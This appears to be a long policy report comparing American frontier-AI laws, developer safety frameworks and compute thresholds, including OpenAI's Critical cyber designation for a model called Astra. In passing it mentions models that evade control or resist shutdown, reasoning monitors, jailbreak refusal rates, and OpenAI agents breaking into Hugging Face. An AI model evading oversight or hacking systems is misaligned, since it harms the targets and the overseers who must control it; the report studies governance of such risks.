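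Large frontier developers must also publish a framework on catastrophic risk that covers outside evaluation, incident response and the security of model weights. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), the security requirement refers to the weights of unreleased models. The state defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without human oversight, or a model that evades control.

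These developers must send quarterly summaries of their risk assessments to a new state office called DIGIT, part of the Department of Financial Services. They have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Developers must also register with the state. Hochul announced in September that registration would begin in November 2026, and the state has since opened a portal with a deadline of 1 January. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, registered developers must pay fees and file a disclosure statement at least every other year. The public can report suspected incidents too.

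The revenue test leaves some capable groups off the register. The run in the cluster example takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no sales could afford it, but would only have the basic duties to publish and report incidents. The older versions would have covered a developer based on its spending. However, a cost test exempts more large runs as computing gets cheaper, which a revenue test avoids.

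Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits of a developer's compliance. In New York, developers instead describe their use of outside evaluators in their own frameworks, but a new centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review the frameworks.

### A secret threshold and a voluntary accord

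Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury noted, but that law does not involve compute thresholds.

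The administration then introduced its own oversight scheme. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

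Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's public criteria. A secret threshold avoids much of what Critch and Krueger feared from published criteria, and it can work here because compliance is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may refuse to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, 30 days may be too short, and attackers may target the sensitive information the agencies collect.

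On 29 September, after a summer of incidents and growing calls for regulation, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page of voluntary commitments to four layers of control. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the accord sets no common testing method. The accord also has no threshold, because it applies to whoever signs it.

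In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

### The bills in Congress

A federal law might still replace the state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill with the same $500 million revenue test. It would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

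The two later split the draft into separate bills. The bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the act would base duties on what a system can do, require review by independent verification organisations, and move the California, New York and Illinois rules to the federal level.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the bill is changing as a result. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the bill. She would also add disclosure and audits for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The recursive self-improvement provision is one of the few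 American proposals that would apply oversight to an ability that makes a developer more powerful, a criterion closer to prepotence than a limit on training compute is.

### Do the rules burden innovation?

Opponents of these laws object to their cost and inconsistency. Trump's June order attributes America's lead in AI partly to the country's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), a submission for the Center for Data Innovation, objected to the compute thresholds in the Commerce rule. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness.

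The available figures don't suggest a heavy burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. An agency has reasons to understate the burden of its own rule, and the estimate does not cover audits or any delay to a release. But the companies concerned spend more than $100 million on a single training run, and the thresholds exempt almost everyone else.

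The complaint about inconsistency has more substance. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and Illinois will require an audit that neither of the other states does. Hochul replied in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that the RAISE Act builds on California's law and creates a "unified benchmark". The two laws do share thresholds, so a developer needs only one calculation to find out whether both apply. Their duties are less unified, although a company that reports everything within 72 hours will usually meet the California deadline too. Inconsistency is an argument for a single federal law, but it doesn't show that developers should have no duties. The Senate seems to have recognized this when it voted 99 to 1 against a broad ban on state AI laws.

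### How far the American rules fit Direction 26

The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Measure | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological models; clusters of 10²⁰ per second | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce reporting rule | Training runs above 10²⁶; clusters above 10²⁰ per second | Proposed only |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and $100 million in training cost | Vetoed September 2024 |
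| California SB 53 | 10²⁶; further duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Registration open; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | In force from the start of 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | In force, voluntary for developers |
| White House accord | Signature | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | What a system can do | Before Congress |

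Executive Order 14110 came closer to claim 1, on registration or audits, than the EU's AI Act does, because its cluster trigger applied to groups and their hardware. In practice it was never a complete match, since Commerce sent its survey to companies it had already identified as model developers, and the general system for cluster owners remained a proposal. Neither California nor New York copied the cluster trigger.

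From January, New York's register will be the closest match to claim 1 in force in the United States. Developers will enter it because of a single large training run and their revenue, so a group that owns 100,000 chips but hasn't begun such a run can stay off it. The audit half of the claim depends on Illinois, where audits have yet to start, and on companies keeping their promises under the accord. Claim 1 therefore remains *partly matched*.

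Duties under the state laws increase with size, a feature Critch and Krueger liked in farm regulation. Developers below 10²⁶ operations have no duties, those above it must make basic disclosures, and large companies must do considerably more. However, no American measure prohibits a kind of AI system outright, so claim 2, on the four bands, also stays at *partly matched*. The closest thing to a prohibition was a single case in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with the voluntary approach of the June order.

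The American record counts against claim 3, that countries would agree on a capacity beyond which nobody may work unobserved. The United States and the EU chose thresholds that differed by a factor of ten, and the US federal government abandoned its own within 15 months. The record gives somewhat more support to Critch and Krueger's hope of winning over people who dislike regulation. In September 2026 an administration that had spent months attacking state AI laws endorsed independent auditors for six of them. But it left the scrutiny voluntary, so a developer that most needs watching can decline to sign.

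## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The FRONTIER Act would base a developer's duties on what its systems can do. Since 2023, AI companies have tried to apply similar rules to themselves in documents they call safety frameworks. A company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. A model that has the ability has crossed a capability threshold, and the company has voluntarily committed to adding safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, developing it further.

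### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold can also be based on the computation used to train a model, as in the EU and California, or on the harm the model is likely to cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that compute should serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, because it is easy to forecast but a very imperfect proxy for danger. They consider capabilities a better guide, and would use them to decide whether a model needs more safeguards. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

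In principle, a risk threshold shows where the capability threshold belongs. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and that society will accept an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year. If all the groups can use a certain model, and it adds x to each group's chance, the limit is reached when

20 × x = 1/10,000, so x = 1/200,000.

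The model is therefore allowed to raise each group's chance by half, so the capability threshold should be set at the level of help that does this. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds when setting capability thresholds, but to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A company that had to stay below a risk threshold would also be tempted to produce low estimates of risk.

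Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. They could choose both the thresholds and what to measure.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. It defined "AI safety levels", modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). Level 1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its Claude models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of the tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

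A model also counted as level 3 if someone could give it these abilities for less than 1% of what its training had cost. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example used one ten-thousandth of the original compute, well under that limit. Anthropic was thus already judging a model partly by what people could turn it into, which is the concern of Direction 28. It also promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

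Compute had a secondary role in Anthropic's framework, where it helped determine when to test. The company repeated its tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Growth in effective compute is the growth in raw compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give warning well before a model reached the threshold. If a model narrowly passed one round, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. Anthropic has since used a ninefold increase per year to illustrate normal progress. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months.

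The buffer did not work. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence. A round of tests had also finished three days late. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and in October 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure and extended the time limit to six months. The failure bears on claim 4, about which resources make a system dangerous, because even a leading developer with full access to its own models could not say how much more compute would give them a dangerous ability.

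Biology caused a different problem. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. By February 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. When it announced a rewrite of the policy that month, Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and stronger models are out before such studies finish.

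Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some of the safeguards it would need for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It therefore divided the policy in two. One part contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version in effect since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds:

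- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage;
- replacing the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind, potentially as deadly as COVID-19;
- being able, in a position of trust, to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely;
- automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

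Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause. It now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models above the research threshold. The first is when it has a clear lead over all competitors. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it makes no promise for the case where a careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous one.

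### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's framework

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which rated risk from "low" to "critical". Under that version, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies capabilities instead. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and requires safeguards before release. A "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and requires safeguards during development as well. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars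 in damage. OpenAI includes only harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy, a condition that would suit a rule about prepotent systems.

OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that these safeguards were missing.

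Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and at first planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a longer interval than Anthropic's. In February 2025 it added recommended security measures for each level. The third version, published in September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation and dealt more fully with models that might resist human attempts to direct them or shut them down. The framework's threshold for AI research concerns misuse of models that speed up AI progress. Google DeepMind says this could result in the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models (quoted in Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*).

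### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on risk assessments and what follows from them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those its competitors already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

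Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model above the research threshold and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish criticism but cannot block a release.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind also leaves these decisions to its own governance bodies. So at all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is too dangerous work for or govern the company that wants to sell it.

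### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's decision on the model it was preparing to release as GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of a Critical threshold. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

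A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes the evidence about Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

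Experts then had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone merely opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from all this that Astra met the threshold.

The evidence is fairly persuasive because an attack on software either works or doesn't, and testers can find out in a few hours. Anthropic's long biology trials don't produce such a clear result. Still, one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to use judgement and chose the more cautious reading.

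Because of the designation, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with known tricks for getting round safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra, so OpenAI also monitors accounts and conversations. Another monitor follows the model's reasoning and stops unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

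OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cited the break-in and the evidence on Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI kept some large runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, then restarted the largest on 28 August.

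That was four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. In the same announcement, it declared its safeguards sufficient for release, so there was never a date on which the promised halt clearly applied. This is defensible, since the purpose of a halt is to get safeguards in place and OpenAI had spent August doing that. But the announcement gave no standard by which outsiders could check whether the safeguards were good enough.

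### How close the thresholds come to prepotence

In their frameworks, developers take superhuman science and engineering more seriously than self-copying or mass manipulation. Critch and Krueger thought any one of these three abilities might make a system prepotent.

Self-copying has become less important in these frameworks. Anthropic made it a trigger for level 3 in 2023, but a year later it decided that the abilities it had in mind did not justify those safeguards, and made them a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing. OpenAI has a category for models that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, which is close to the idea of a system that nobody can stop. But this is a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI's framework also once covered manipulation. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported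 that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It now handles them through its usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added its manipulation level five months later.

Automated AI research matters because a system that improves AI quickly could acquire all the other dangerous abilities in a short time. The term has several definitions.

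| Source | The threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold One | A developer would lose more productivity without AI agents than if it laid off half its engineers and researchers |
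| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold Two | AI agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for faster progress differ more than they seem to, because progress compounds. Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, its threshold is 9², or 81-fold growth in a year. OpenAI's threshold is five times the normal speed, which would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold growth, if it continued for a whole year. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures calendar time between generations of models, but a developer could be far above Anthropic's threshold and still below this part of OpenAI's.

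Both companies also rely partly on signs that appear late. OpenAI calls the faster arrival of new models a "lagging indicator". Anthropic can count its doubling as soon as it expects one, but that expectation is hard for anyone else to check. Evidence that arrives after several months of acceleration could be useless for a prepotent system.

Anthropic has revised its definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, which can double without doubling progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if the overall pace stayed constant, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, because other sources of progress were running out. It had reasons for this, since a steady trend may well continue. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult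 to operationalize".

Threshold Two, from Clymer and colleagues, comes closest to the criteria sought in Direction 26. They define "catastrophic" as able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people, "rapidly" as within about a year, "little compute" as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and "little human help" as a handful of people with generic technical skills. If a leading run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute limit is 10²⁸. The definition covers the resources a group would need as well as what its model can do. It still falls short of prepotence because humanity could survive such a disaster and perhaps stop the system that caused it. Nobody has shown how to test for the threshold in advance, and Clymer and colleagues offer their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

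### Flexible rules and broken promises

Developers have good reasons to want to revise their frameworks. Tests go out of date, and safeguards specified years in advance may be wrong for the model they are eventually applied to. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because fixed tests can miss new dangers. Strict rules can also backfire. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that if crossing a threshold means a costly pause, the company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed it.

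Anthropic's main argument in 2026 was that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept that this is a real problem, and prefer an honest change of policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also point out that the old pause commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

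Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewritten policy broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They add that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff working on safety.

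The threshold for AI research shows how easily a developer can loosen its rules just when they begin to matter. Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy, removing this threshold and keeping only a much higher one. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had separately promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, but outsiders still had no way to hold it to the original rule.

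The case for flexibility is convincing for tests and for the details of safeguards, where the science keeps changing. It is much weaker for the consequences of crossing a threshold, which are supposed to bind the company when a stop would be expensive. Astra supports the developers' case to some extent, because OpenAI announced an unwelcome finding when it might have used the vagueness of the word "many" to avoid doing so. But the finding led to some delay and some restrictions on customers, and a company might be less forthcoming if it faced a long halt.

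### How far the frameworks fit Direction 26

Anthropic's first policy matches parts of claim 2, on the four bands of AI work, surprisingly well. Its Level 1 corresponds to activity that everyone should consider obviously safe, a band that the EU's Act includes only by omission. Its higher levels correspond to the second band, precautions that developers apply to themselves, which all three frameworks cover in great detail. None of them covers the fourth band. OpenAI's halt would end once it had specified suitable safeguards, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its goal was "not to prohibit development" of more dangerous models.

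Critch and Krueger also wanted society to agree on where the bands begin, but each company has set its own thresholds and changed them. The frameworks and the AI Act, which provides the third band, together cover most of the scheme. No single set of rules covers that much, and the ban on the most dangerous systems is missing. Claim 2 remains *partly matched*.

The frameworks do little by themselves for claim 1, on registration and audits, because a company that tests its own models is not under outside oversight. They matter more where the law requires large developers to publish them, as in California and New York, but even there the developers choose the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

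Anthropic now recommends something very similar to Direction 26. It wants third parties to determine which developers must analyse their risks and argue that their systems are safe, and to judge whether those arguments are adequate. It also wants to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The recommendation doesn't specify how the third parties would identify developers that need oversight, and they can't use a capability threshold to do so until there is a model to test.

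## Whether compute shows which developers are dangerous

A regulator who wants to oversee a developer before there is a model to test needs some other sign of danger. The laws of the EU, California and New York mostly use training compute. Critch and Krueger wanted research to come first. Claim 4 is about whether anyone has found out which resources are necessary or sufficient for an AI system to dominate its competitors, including humans. The experiment closest to the ones they suggested was on a board game and appeared ten months after their report.

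### Compute and playing strength in Hex

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He chose Hex because changing the size of the board makes the game easier or harder. He trained the networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a network improves by playing against itself. He then had 2,800 snapshots from different stages of training play each other, with 1,024 games for each pair. The best matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. Even the longest training runs took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a billionth of California's threshold.

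Jones rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. Until a player neared perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 points. By the usual Elo formula, a player with k times its opponent's compute therefore wins with probability

P = k^1.25 ÷ (k^1.25 + 1).

With twice the compute it wins about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds, and with ten times the compute about 95%.

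Playing strength rose smoothly with compute, without the sudden jump Jones had wondered about. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and results on small boards accurately predicted those on larger ones. This is a modest version of the theory Critch and Krueger hoped for, one that forecasts the outcome of a contest without holding it. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar relationships, some of them only partial, in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers.

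All these players used AlphaZero, whereas Critch and Krueger wanted measurements for several families of algorithms. The results show how much compute is sufficient for perfect Hex with this method, but not how much is necessary, because a better method might need less. Extrapolating from Hex to human society is also a much bigger leap than extrapolating from a small board to a large one, because nobody knows what perfect play against society would look like or what board size society would correspond to.

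### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the main defence of compute thresholds, makes a smaller claim than the one Critch and Krueger wanted to establish. It argues that compute is linked to risk through three correlations. More compute usually lowers a model's "loss", its error in predicting text or other data. Lower loss usually means greater abilities, and greater abilities usually mean greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so the paper calls compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

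They defend it anyway because it has practical advantages. A developer can easily calculate compute and estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design. With a given method, a developer can't use less compute without getting a weaker model. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold mostly spares small companies and universities.

Like Koessler and colleagues, Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as a first filter. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before starting a full risk assessment. They also think cruder measures should carry lighter duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) likewise distinguishes between light and heavy duties. If a law requires a harmless developer to register, little is lost, and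 the government learns who is building large models. A rule that stops a developer from releasing a model needs much better evidence.

The defence of compute thresholds is strongest for general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether they make sense for specialised biological tools, which generally need about a hundredth of the compute and depend more on the quality of their data.

### Hooker's objections

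The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who in 2024 led Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI developer Cohere. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Hooker's first premise is that the relationship between compute and ability is changing quickly. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models roughly doubled in two years, from 39% to 77%. These examples show that size is a poor guide to ability, but they don't by themselves show that compute is, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 176 billion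 if its developers use 22 times as much text. But Hooker also lists cleaner data, distillation and better training methods, which do reduce the compute a developer needs.

Her second premise is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, work best for loss. They are often unreliable for particular skills, and researchers may fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some skills are exceptions, such as writing code, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude. Anthropic's experience generally supports her premise, since the company could not establish how much more compute would bring its models to a dangerous threshold.

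Hooker also objects that lawmakers never scientifically justified 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as the point where danger begins. Both numbers reflected the state of the industry at the time.

She also worries about evasion. Under Executive Order 14110, a developer could have avoided the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological data below half of the training set. The law may also count several modest models separately even when they work together as one powerful system. The European Commission's guidelines have since settled some of her questions about counting, for example by including synthetic data and fine-tuning, but they still count one model at a time.

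Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Regulators would rank models on an index that includes compute and tests of specific dangers, then examine the top 5% to 10%. This would keep the workload predictable and the threshold up to date. But it would suit Direction 26 badly, because whether a model is prepotent doesn't depend on how it compares with other models. Regulators would examine the same share of new models even if all of them were harmless, and would miss most of the dangerous ones if half were dangerous.

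Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role of thresholds in existing law. Both sides agree that compute alone should not be used to judge how dangerous a model is, but they disagree about whether it is a good enough starting point. Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument for a duty to register, but Hooker is more convincing on claim 4, because a measure can be useful for sorting developers even if nobody knows how it relates to danger.

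Experts more broadly are similarly divided over what role compute thresholds should play. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Some valued compute thresholds because outsiders can check them, while others thought developers could game them or that they would soon stop working. But participants widely agreed that compute should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and Schuett and colleagues warn that asking about thresholds at all may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

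### How quickly a threshold erodes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defends compute governance at length, but concedes that many of the approach's methods will gradually become less effective as hardware and software improve.

How fast this happens depends mainly on algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute, implies that algorithms contribute a factor of only 2.25 if raw compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler report. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the research behind the threefold estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern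 language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2.

The table applies these two rates, and a faster one of six, to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | Time until it takes less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |

At all three rates, a developer could within three years match a model that now meets California's threshold while using too little compute to reach even the EU's. Better hardware also lowers the cost. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years, or a factor of 2.7 in three years. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the price of a $100 million training run to about $1.4 million over three years.

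A fixed threshold also covers more models as leading developers use more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A regulator would therefore have reason to raise the threshold to keep the workload manageable, but also to lower it as efficiency gains allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold may not need to fall by the full gain in efficiency, since society may get better at defending itself. That may be true of cyberattacks, but it is less reassuring for a system that nobody could stop.

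### Compute spent after training

When a model "reasons", it uses extra computation on a question while it is in use, for example by writing out intermediate steps or trying several answers. None of this counts as training compute. The Hex players similarly searched through possible moves before choosing one. Jones found that on the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search, so two equally strong players could have very different training totals.

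In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements after the main training run could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. They thought such improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) expresses more concern, because enough computation at run time might make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. An older model such as GPT-4, though, might gain little from 100,000 times its normal run-time compute. One possible fix is a second, lower threshold for some systems. But the danger would then depend partly on how someone uses the model, which the developer may not know when training starts.

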